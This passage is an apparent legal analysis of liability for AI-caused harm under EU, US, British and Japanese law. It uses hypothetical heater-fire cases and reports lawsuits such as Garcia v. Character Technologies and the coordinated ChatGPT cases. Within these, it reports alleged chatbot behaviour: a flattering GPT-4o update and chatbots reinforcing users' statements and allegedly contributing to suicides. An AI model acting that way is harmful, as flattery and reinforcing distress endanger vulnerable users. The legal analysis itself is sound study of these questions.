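Under Article 12(2), the manufacturer of a finished product has no recourse against the manufacturer of a defective software component if the component's manufacturer was a small enterprise or microenterprise when it placed the software on the market and the product's manufacturer waived recourse by contract. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros. The staff and finances of partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a laboratory of twelve people that belongs to a large technology group does not qualify.

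Few providers of foundation models are that small, but companies that supply app makers with speech recognition or a specialised fine-tuned model may be. Legislators wanted to support innovation by such firms, and recital 54 notes that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable for its components anyway.

The waiver protects a small supplier only from the app maker, and the family can still sue the supplier for 300,000 euros. Article 12(2) does not require the app maker to reimburse a supplier that has paid first. Under the German bill, each company's share depends on who mainly caused the damage "unless otherwise provided", so the supplier could argue that the waiver was meant to make the app maker bear the whole cost. A careful supplier would also have the app maker expressly promise to reimburse it, which is known as an indemnity.

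It is less clear whether large providers can obtain the same waiver. An app maker could argue that legislators would not have written a special rule for small firms if everyone were free to exclude recourse. The German government considers Article 12(2) a mere clarification and left it out of its bill, reasoning that companies may always waive claims against each other as long as the injured person loses nothing. The Directive's text supports the government's view, since Article 15 forbids limits on liability only in relation to the injured person. On that reading, large providers can cap what they owe their business customers, subject to national rules on unfair contract terms.

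### What providers promise their business customers

Providers use this freedom to limit their liability. TermScout, a contract analysis company, found in 2025 that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 33 per cent offered an indemnity against intellectual property claims. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with business customers reportedly caps its liability for most claims at the fees the customer has paid over twelve months. ConductAtlas, an archive of terms, rated the severity of the clause limiting liability "High" in May 2026 (*OpenAI Business Terms*, 2026).

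OpenAI does offer an indemnity, but it covers a different risk. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend the indemnity for customers that use its models through a programming interface to claims that the output "infringes a third party's intellectual property right". Exceptions apply, including one that depends on what the customer or its users knew or should have known. The indemnity may help an app maker that faces a copyright claim over generated text, but not one whose assistant has burned a guest.

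Suppose the app maker pays its provider 2,000 euros a month and the contract caps the provider's liability at twelve months' fees, or 24,000 euros. A court assigns the provider 80 per cent of the 300,000 euros, or 240,000. If the cap applies to recourse, the app maker recovers only 24,000 of that.

The table shows who ends up paying when the family claims from the app maker and a court would divide the loss 20 to 80. The family receives the full 300,000 euros in every row, if the app maker has the money.

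| Situation | App maker bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pays its share | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Contract caps recourse at 24,000 | 276,000 | 24,000 |
| Provider is bankrupt and pays nothing | 300,000 | 0 |
| Provider is a small firm and the app maker waived recourse | 300,000 | 0 |
| Provider proves that the app maker's design caused the defect | 300,000 | 0 |

An app maker that pays the family probably can't avoid the cap by taking over the family's claim, which has no cap. Under German law, a company that pays a joint debt takes over the creditor's claim against the other debtors, but only as far as the company is entitled to recourse. If the contract limits recourse to 24,000 euros, the app maker probably acquires no more than that.

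### The objection that the smallest company pays first

The company closest to the family is often the smallest in the chain. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds software with an AI coding tool, planned to start testing a first app with outside users in mid-December 2026, and argues that product liability will matter more than the AI Act to one-person businesses and small firms that write their own software. If an app like that ran on a hosted model and controlled a heater, its maker could owe 300,000 euros because a much larger company had changed the model overnight.

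Under joint liability, the family can sue the provider at the same time as the small app maker, and a lawyer who sees that the app maker has only 40,000 euros will do so. But the claim against the app maker is easier, because the family has to show only that the assistant was unsafe. To win against the provider, it must show that the model itself was unsafe. An app maker with enough money or insurance will therefore often pay first and then wait to recover money from the provider. If it pays in 2028 and wins against the provider in 2031, it has gone three years without 240,000 euros and has also had to pay its lawyers. A small firm could go bankrupt while it waits, even if the court later finds that the provider was mainly responsible.

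If each company paid only its own share instead of being jointly liable, the app maker would be better off, but the family would lose the provider's share if the provider went bankrupt. If the provider alone were liable, it would pay for badly designed assistants that it had never seen. The small company's main difficulty is its contract with the provider, and the Directive does little about that. Article 12(2) helps small firms that supply software to larger ones, but no rule helps small firms that buy from much larger ones. Legislators could keep the family's claim as it is and forbid large providers to cap what small app makers can recover from them for injuries and fires. Providers would probably charge more for models that control appliances, but the price would include the cost of the accidents.

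The Directive also doesn't cover the app maker's own losses, because it compensates only individuals. If customers return their assistants after the fire and sales collapse, the app maker has to rely on its contract with the provider, including the cap. In an interview with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says members of the European Parliament have a similar worry, that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm.

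A cap also makes the final cost depend on whom the family sues. If it claims from the app maker, the provider ends up paying 24,000 euros. If it claims from the provider, the cap is no defence, so the provider pays 300,000 and, unless the contract also indemnifies it, recovers only the app maker's 60,000. The provider's net cost is then 240,000, ten times as much, although its update and the app maker's missing safeguard are the same in both cases. An app maker that receives a claim therefore has good reason to tell the family at once whose model the assistant used.

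## The view that strict product liability does not fit AI models

Disputes over recourse arise once somebody has compensated the family under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. In a public consultation from October 2021 to January 2022, most of the businesses that replied considered strict liability disproportionate for AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal for a separate law on claims based on carelessness.

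Critics of strict product liability for AI models argue that a model's answers are information and not a product, that a developer cannot foresee every later use or change, and that the AI Act already imposes enough duties. They would rather rely on safety regulation, contracts or a fault rule, under which a company pays only if it was careless.

### Whether bad advice can be a defective product

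The first argument draws on *Krone*, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a newspaper's horseradish tip that injured a reader. Two Austrian courts had dismissed the reader's claim before the Austrian Supreme Court referred a question to the EU court.

In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held, according to its press release, that a defect must lie in the characteristics of the product itself, including its presentation and use. The newspaper's advice about horseradish did not relate to the newspaper itself, which was only the medium for a service, and the 1985 rules do not cover services. The publisher, printer and author were therefore not strictly liable. The reader could still sue for carelessness or under a contract if national law allowed it.

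The ruling applies whether or not the publisher controlled the text, as Mantrov (2023) points out in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage*. Under it, a newspaper is defective only if something physical about it causes harm, such as ink that irritates the skin. Machnikowski (2022), in *Product Liability for Information products?*, accepts the result but not all of the court's reasoning. The new Directive keeps the distinction between information and products, and recital 13 gives the content of media files and e-books as examples of information.

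Suppose the home assistant cannot operate appliances and only answers questions. A resident asks whether wet towels can dry on the heater overnight, the assistant says yes, and the resulting fire causes 300,000 euros of injury and damage. The app maker would rely on the court's statement that the 1985 rules exclude advice that "concerns the use of another physical item". The heater is separate from the assistant, and the resident decided to act on the answer.

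The resident can reply, with good reason, that an assistant exists to answer questions, so a dangerous answer is a fault in how the product works, whereas a newspaper with a false tip in it still works as a newspaper. The Directive also covers more than the 1985 rules did. Recital 17 gives the traffic data in a navigation system as an example of a related service. Traffic data are information that a driver acts on, and if wrong data can make a navigation system defective, it is hard to see why wrong advice about heaters could never make an assistant defective.

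The app maker could object that people can turn almost any complaint about information into a complaint about whatever produced it. The horseradish reader, for example, might have blamed the newspaper's proofreading. Courts will need to separate the two kinds of complaint, and the most workable way is probably to ask where the mistake came from.

| How the assistant came to recommend the towels | Closer to | Why |
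|---|---|---|
| It read out a web page that recommended this | The newspaper | The program passed on somebody else's mistake correctly |
| The web page warned against it, and the model's summary reversed the warning | A faulty program | The mistake arose when the software ran |
| The small company had fine-tuned the model on unchecked tips from a web forum | Disputed | Other people wrote the bad tips, but the company built them into its product |
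| The provider's silent update removed a warning that the earlier version gave | A faulty program | The same question had produced a safe answer before the update |

American courts have faced similar questions in lawsuits over chatbots.

Mantrov takes the argument much further, concluding that under the old 1985 directive, neither the producer of a home heating appliance nor the developer of its program is liable if a fault in the program causes a fire. This goes beyond the ruling, because the court excluded advice that had nothing to do with the newspaper, while a heater's control program determines what the heater does. It also conflicts with the Commission's view of programs already inside an appliance. But defendants in claims over older assistants will have reason to cite Mantrov's reading for years.

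### Uses and changes that nobody foresaw

A kettle maker knows what people do with kettles and can list most of the ways they misuse them, but the provider of a foundation model does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to run a heater. The Directive's test for a defect is awkward to apply to such a model because it depends partly on a product's intended purpose, and the model has no particular purpose. Under a fault rule, liability depends on what the company did, including whether it tested for known failures, published the model's limits and corrected the faults that users reported. A provider can answer those questions before release, but it cannot know in advance whether a court will call its model defective.

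A fault rule would also reward compliance, because a company that had met every safety duty would usually owe nothing after an accident, while under strict liability it may have to pay the full sum. A fault rule can also cover harms that the Directive leaves out. The Commission's 2022 proposal applied to any type of victim and any type of damage that national law recognises, so the shop next door could have used it after the fire, as could the tenant whom a letting agency's model rejected because of a foreign surname.

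A provider can still use the later-defect defence for changes outside its control, which weakens the argument about foresight. Unforeseen uses are mainly a problem for the provider, since an app maker knows what its assistant is for. Recital 32 leaves the risk of unforeseen behaviour with the manufacturer.

Contracts between a model's provider and its customers cannot fill the gap. The provider can forbid customers to connect the model to a heater, or charge them more if they do, but a guest burned by the heater has no contract with either company.

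Deciding who should bear the loss is harder when nobody was careless. If the provider and the app maker had both run every test that a reasonable company would run, and the assistant had switched on the heater anyway, the family would bear the whole 300,000 euros under a fault rule and the companies would bear it under strict liability. Recital 2 of the Directive describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of dividing such risks fairly, a claim the European Parliament and Council copied almost word for word from the 1985 text. Critics can fairly answer that repeating a claim does not prove it, and that the Commission chose a fault rule when it proposed a law specifically for AI.

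### The fault rule that the EU withdrew

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with a revision of the product liability rules. The revised rules would impose strict liability for defective products, while the directive would make negligence claims easier for other harm caused by AI. The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for especially risky uses of AI, but postponed the idea to a review five years after the national laws were due, partly because the products in question were not yet widely on sale. It also decided against reversing the burden of proof, which would have made companies show that they had been careful, because it feared discouraging innovation.

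The proposal COM(2022)496 would still have required claimants to prove fault under national law, but would have given them two kinds of help. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the articles.

The first was a disclosure rule. A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a "high-risk" AI system, the AI Act's category for uses such as recruitment and medical devices. Someone who had not yet sued could ask for an order if the company had refused to provide the evidence and their claim was plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

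The second was a presumption of causation. A court would presume that the defendant's carelessness had led to the AI system's output if three conditions were met:

- the claimant had shown, or the court had presumed, that the defendant breached a legal duty meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the claimant had shown that the output caused the damage.

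For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

The proposal would have given the family little help in the silent-update case. A home assistant is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The family would have had to prove, without access to the provider's records, that the provider broke a legal duty, for example by skipping a required test. Only then could the court have presumed that the breach caused the model to treat a question as an order.

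The new presumptions would not have helped the resident with the wet towels. Recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person acted on it, because the Commission thought causation was then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true of the link between the towels and the fire, but less convincing for why the model recommended the towels. Someone hurt by advice could therefore have lost the strict liability claim, because advice is information, and then had to bring an ordinary negligence claim without the presumptions.

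Parliament suspended work on the proposed AI liability directive until it had adopted the AI Act. Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that a September 2024 study by Parliament's research service recommended a wider law covering software in general. The study also said the Commission should take account of Parliament's earlier call for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the German centre-right member Axel Voss, who was in charge of the proposal in Parliament, warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability. His own group nevertheless joined the liberals and the right-wing Patriots in rejecting the proposal in the internal market committee.

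The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Negligence claims over AI now depend on each country's own law, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). This is partly true, because the proposal let member states define fault themselves and keep rules that favoured claimants more. But without it companies still face 27 national regimes. In 2022 the Commission estimated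 that harmonising them would add between 500 million and 1.1 billion euros to the value of the EU's AI market. That forecast predates most products built on foundation models, so the figures deserve little weight, but it does show that the Commission then expected clearer liability rules to save companies money.

### Fines and compensation

The remaining argument is that the AI Act makes further liability unnecessary. The Act requires companies to deal with risks before anyone is hurt, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. On this view, strict liability adds legal fees and insurance premiums without giving companies any new guidance, because courts decide what counts as a defect one accident at a time. Some critics also expect strict liability to slow releases. According to Jahangir, Virkkunen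 repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous AI agents.

A week later, members of the European Parliament argued about this in Strasbourg during a debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, wanted a liability law that would also cover the testing and development of models, according to Stanciuc. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, accused both groups of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones.

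*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal but had met "big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. His account explains why the proposal failed, but does not show whether injured people need it. The centre-right was divided, since in the same debate Voss proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements.

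Kokalari argues for relying on the AI Act instead of liability, but some of the duties meant to make liability unnecessary do not yet apply. Kokalari led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments that delayed a core part of the Act. Even a complete AI Act would not compensate the family whose house burned down. If the AI Office fined a provider 10 million euros after a heater fire, the family would receive none of it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act, makes this point, as did the Commission in a 2022 proposal, which said that safety requirements give injured people no individual relief. A commentary from the think tank CEPA adds that small businesses and citizens who adopt AI now bear most of the risk. The Act requires companies to keep records about high-risk systems, but the Commission noted in that proposal that the Act gives injured people no right to see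 them.

A fault rule would at least provide compensation, but only to people who can show what the company did wrong. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal member, said at a seminar on chatbots and children in November 2026 that a parent may see what a chatbot said but can hardly find out how the company designed it to respond to a lonely or distressed child. The main speaker was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, and who believes that his conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service, contributed to his death. If a European parent in the same position sued, the company might classify the conversation as information, and a negligence claim would depend on design records that only the company holds. When the Commission withdrew its proposal, it said that it would assess whether a new one was warranted. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots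 harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) lists how easily such families can seek redress as one question for that assessment.

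## American, British and Japanese law on the same cases

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a federal court in Florida, relying on existing American product liability law. Congress has never passed a general product liability statute, so each state's courts and legislature set the rules, and federal judges apply state law in these cases. Britain and Japan have national statutes that resemble the EU's 1985 Directive. None of the three countries has a general rule like Article 11(2) of the new Directive, which takes the later-defect defence away from a company that still controls its software, so the silent-update case is harder for the family in all three.

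### How American states treat altered products

Most American states took strict liability from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under it, a business that sells a dangerously defective product is liable even if it was careful, but only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold".

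US states disagree about which changes to a product protect its original seller. New York's leading case, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), concerns a plastics factory that cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production. A teenage worker's hand went through the hole and into the machine. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because the factory had substantially altered the machine after buying it. The court added in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about alterations it can foresee. California protects sellers less. Under its standard jury instructions, a seller must prove that the modification was too extraordinary to foresee and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

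In the fine-tuning case, the provider could argue that the small company's training was like the hole in the safety gate. A New York court might accept this, but a Californian court probably would not, since companies publish weights partly so that others can fine-tune them. The provider would then rely on the rule for component makers, who in most states are liable only if the component itself was defective or they took a substantial part in designing the finished product. A provider that only posted its weights online had no part in designing the assistant, so the guest would have to show that the original model already treated remarks as orders. The small company has neither defence, because it altered the model before selling the assistant.

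The silent-update case is less certain. American courts generally judge a product by its condition at the time of sale, and the app maker sold an assistant that worked. The family's best argument against the app maker is again that letting the assistant control the heater unchecked was a design defect from the start. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can win by showing that a product's design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Few manufacturers could prove that about a design with no confirmation step. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, which here would be a confirmation step that takes a few lines of code.

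The alteration rule does not help the provider, which made the change itself and delivered the new version to the family unaltered. The family can also point to the previous version as the safer alternative design. Under Article 7(3) of the Directive, the existence of a safer version would not by itself make the new one defective. The provider's strongest defence in the United States is that a hosted model is not a product.

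### Whether a chatbot is a product

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption, and adds things such as electricity when people buy and use them in a similar way. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother blamed a risk-scoring program after a man released before trial allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court applying New Jersey law held that the program was not a product, because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially.

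Judges have also disagreed about how product liability law applies to social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two Californian rulings from 2023. In one, a state judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". In the other, a federal judge refused to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each disputed function was a product.

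Judge Anne Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 21 May 2025, when she refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. As Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains, she separated the content of the chatbot's messages from its design, meaning its default settings, its reinforcement of what users say and its lack of safeguards. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. At that stage she would not hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, on the allegation that Google's technology underlay the app, a ruling that matters to every provider whose model runs inside someone else's product.

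The ruling has limited authority because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review it. Still, the distinction between content and design suits the heater cases well. A command that switches on a heater is not an idea or an opinion, so a judge who followed Conway could easily call the assistant a product. Advice to dry wet towels on the heater would be harder to classify, as it is under the Directive.

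OpenAI rejects this reasoning. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company's filings in California call ChatGPT a "software-based service". Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content supplied by others. That defence is a poor fit for an assistant's command, because the model generated the command.

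Claimants also have to say what was wrong with the design. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative AI system makes the choices it does. Claimants would lose if they had to find the faulty weights, but they can criticise decisions people made, such as leaving out a filter, skipping a test or letting the model act without confirmation. In March 2026 a Californian jury accepted this kind of argument outside AI when it found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. Negligence does not depend on whether the platforms are products, so the verdict does not settle the dispute over strict liability.

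### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The fullest test of these arguments will probably come from San Francisco. Under the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, one judge manages twelve suits against OpenAI from four Californian counties as coordination proceeding 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported coordination, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and the bank that brought one of the other suits opposed it.

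The number of suits has grown since. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in mid-October, which Tech Justice Law expects to join the proceeding. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on the same day, accusing it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety. The states' suits resemble consumer protection cases and depend much less on whether ChatGPT is a product.

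In the petition attached to the court's order, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that the first eight suits all concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update that April, but the update cannot explain every case. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before its release.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their claim therefore depends on the replacement of one model by another. Raine's parents list strict liability for design and for failure to warn first among the claims in their *First Amended Complaint*. They also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its guidelines on how the model should handle talk of suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025. If they are right,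 the harmful change was in OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour, and comparing model names alone would not reveal it.

OpenAI made the change in all eight suits. The only defendants listed in the petition are OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman and, in the Raine case, unnamed employees and investors. The cases therefore resemble the silent-update case, except that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT directly to users, with no app maker in between. They will clarify little about liability for fine-tuning by another company. The strict liability claims also avoid the problem of later defects, because the plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o was defective when OpenAI supplied it, not that an older, safe ChatGPT became defective afterwards.

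The later rulings have mostly concerned procedure. In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a wrongful death suit in federal court, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of the state proceeding. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he had substantial doubt that the state cases would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal and state judges may therefore reach different answers on whether ChatGPT is a product. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

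### The AI LEAD Act and the Illinois bill

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S.2937) in September 2025. The bill would give claimants a federal rule and settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by treating them all as products. Injured people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the system. They could also sue under strict liability if the system was unreasonably dangerous "at the time of sale or distribution". The bill covers financial loss and reputational injury, which the Directive does not.

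The bill calls a company that uses or operates an AI system a deployer, and makes it liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system. A modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- the developer neither authorised the change nor could reasonably have anticipated it when the system left its control;
- the change alters the system's purpose, use, function or design.

Changes that only reduce a risk do not count as substantial modifications. The developer avoids strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, so a provider whose model contributed to the fire would still be liable.

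A company that publishes weights under a licence allowing modification has authorised fine-tuning and can hardly deny anticipating it, so the small company's training would usually not be a substantial modification. Reading general licences this way would leave Article 8(2) of the Directive without effect for open-weight models, but the bill's wording supports it. The small company would still be liable as the developer of its own assistant, because the bill includes fine-tuning in its definition of "design" and treats anyone who designs a system as a developer. The provider would be liable if its original model was already unreasonably dangerous when it released the weights.

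In the silent-update case, the provider could not use the exemption for unauthorised changes, because it made the change itself. But the bill does not specify when a company "distributes" a hosted model that it keeps changing. The provider would argue for the day it first offered the model, and the family would argue for the day of the update. The family has the better argument, because the faulty version did not exist before the update, but adding a sentence to the bill could settle the point.

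The biggest difference from the Directive would be the treatment of app makers. A court would have to dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer was taking part, could pay and was subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer had modified or misused the system. A small business that only ran someone else's assistant would then no longer have to pay first and wait years to be reimbursed. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would pay in its place and could seek reimbursement. The app maker in the silent-update case might not benefit, because it designed the assistant and so is probably a developer too.

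The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability to a deployer. Small app makers, whom the Directive doesn't protect from such limits, could then recover more from their providers.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. At the end of September 2026, senators of both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for AI companies, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. If a later Congress passed it unchanged, it would cover all suits filed from then on, even over earlier harm, according to the sponsors' summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence,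 and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which Senator Rachel Ventura introduced as SB3502 in February, would make deployers liable as developers if they made a "material and substantial change" to a system. Claimants would have to prove carelessness. The bill exempts businesses with fewer than 20 employees from the definition of deployer, but not from the definition of developer, which includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. The exemption would therefore not help the small company in the fine-tuning case.

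### Britain

The United Kingdom put the 1985 Directive into the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and kept the Act when it left the EU. The new Directive does not change the Act, but a British company that sells assistants in Germany will face German law. Northern Ireland's rules may end up closer to the EU's, because a post-Brexit agreement keeps many EU rules on goods in force there.

The 1987 Act covers "any goods or electricity", including a product that forms part of another, and does not mention software. In a 1996 dispute between the city of St Albans and the computer company ICL, one appeal judge thought that a disk carrying a program was goods but that the program alone was not. In *Software Incubator* (2021), a case about payments to sales agents, the EU's Court of Justice held, however, that supplying a program by download could be a sale of goods. Neither court was applying the 1987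 Act. A British court would probably accept that an assistant sold as a device, including its software, is a product, and doubt that downloaded weights or a hosted model are products by themselves.

Section 4 of the Act keeps the 1985 later-defect defence, and Parliament has added no exception for updates. The state-of-knowledge defence still depends on the time of supply. The Act is clearer than the Directive about when a component maker can escape liability by blaming the finished product's design. The defect must be "wholly attributable" to that design or to instructions from the finished product's maker.

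Under section 40 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a trader supplies digital content that the trader or a third party may later modify, the content must still be of satisfactory quality after the modification, and safety is part of quality. The person who bought the assistant could therefore sue the app maker in contract over the provider's unannounced update, without proving carelessness. A guest who was burned normally could not, because the guest has no contract with the app maker.

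Parliament has legislated directly on altered software in one field, self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victims of an accident and can then recover from whoever is responsible. The policy may exclude an insured person's own losses if that person made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update. Parliament has not extended this scheme to household products.

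The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced in 2025 that it would review the 1987 Act, including its treatment of digital products and AI. It expected to consult the public in the second half of 2026. Recommendations and then a bill would have to follow, so the 1987 Act will probably govern claims over fires for some years.

### Japan

Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property. Japanese civil law treats only tangible things as movable property, so the Act does not cover software alone. But if faulty software makes a device unsafe, the device is defective and its manufacturer is liable. An importer counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that puts its name on the product as if it had made it.

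The Act has no separate later-defect defence, because the injured person must prove that the product was defective when the manufacturer delivered it. The family in the silent-update case is therefore worse off than in Britain, where the app maker has to prove that the defect came later. The manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at delivery was not enough to discover the defect. A component maker is not liable if it was not negligent and the defect resulted from the design instructions of the finished product's maker.

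Japanese law allows more parties to claim. Companies can sue under the Act, which covers business property, so the shop next door could recover its losses from the small company after the fire, though it has no claim under the Directive.

Where the Act does not apply, claimants rely on the Civil Code's general rule on negligence. The government has tried to clarify what that rule requires of AI companies without amending it. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in April 2024, divide responsibilities among developers, companies that build AI into services, and businesses that use AI. Under the guidelines, developers should pass on information about a model's risks and limits. The guidelines are voluntary, but a court could consult them when deciding how a careful company would have behaved, and they could count against a provider that changed a hosted model without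 telling app makers.

In 2025 Japan's economy ministry convened a study group on civil liability for AI. Its guide to applying existing law distinguishes AI that supports a person's judgement from AI that people rely on instead of their own judgement. A home assistant that runs a heater without asking seems to be the second type, which makes it harder for its maker to argue that the resident should have checked. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages research and use but contains no rules on compensation.

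### The two cases side by side

The table covers claims by an injured guest, assuming that the assistant is a physical device that went on sale after 8 December 2026 and that EU countries have put the Directive into national law.

| | Small company that fine-tuned | Provider of the open weights | App maker after a silent update | Provider of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Strictly liable | Strictly liable if the original model had the fault and the release was commercial | Strictly liable | Strictly liable |
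| United States | Strictly liable | Strictly liable only if the original model had the fault and weights count as a product | Strictly liable if the lack of a check was already a design defect | Strictly liable if the model counts as a product; otherwise negligence |
| Britain | Strictly liable | Probably negligence only | Strictly liable only if the original design was defective | Probably negligence only |
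| Japan | Strictly liable | Negligence only | Strictly liable only if the guest proves that the original design was defective | Negligence only |

The small company is liable everywhere because it sold a device that was already unsafe. If it had sold the assistant only as an app for the resident's phone, it could dispute strict liability in the United States and Britain, and in Japan the guest would have to prove negligence. The Directive applies equally to devices and apps.

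The countries differ most over the provider that changes a hosted model. In Britain and Japan, the guest would need to show that the provider tested the update carelessly. The claim against the app maker for omitting a confirmation step is more practical, but it would be weaker for a product whose risks no simple check could remove.

Some families outside the United States have sued in American courts. Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, is among those suing OpenAI in San Francisco. A family injured in Vienna before Austria adopts its new law might also consider suing an American provider in the United States, because the old Austrian act may give it no claim over a hosted model. American courts can decline cases they think belong in another country, and a provider that expected to do better in Vienna would ask them to.

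## When fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification

The AI LEAD Act would create a single American definition of a substantial modification. The EU has several, each written for a different law, and Article 4(18) of the Directive determines which one applies to a claim for compensation. This matters because a company that substantially modifies another company's product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, while a provider's own substantial update counts as a new product. The small company's fine-tuning in the running case is millions of times too small to count under a definition based on computing power, but it probably counts under one based on danger.

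### Safety law first, then a general test

Product safety law sets the requirements a product must meet to be on sale. Under Article 4(18)(a), a change to a product already on the market is substantial if the relevant EU or national safety rules treat it as substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a court applies the general test in Article 4(18)(b). A change must then meet both of these conditions:

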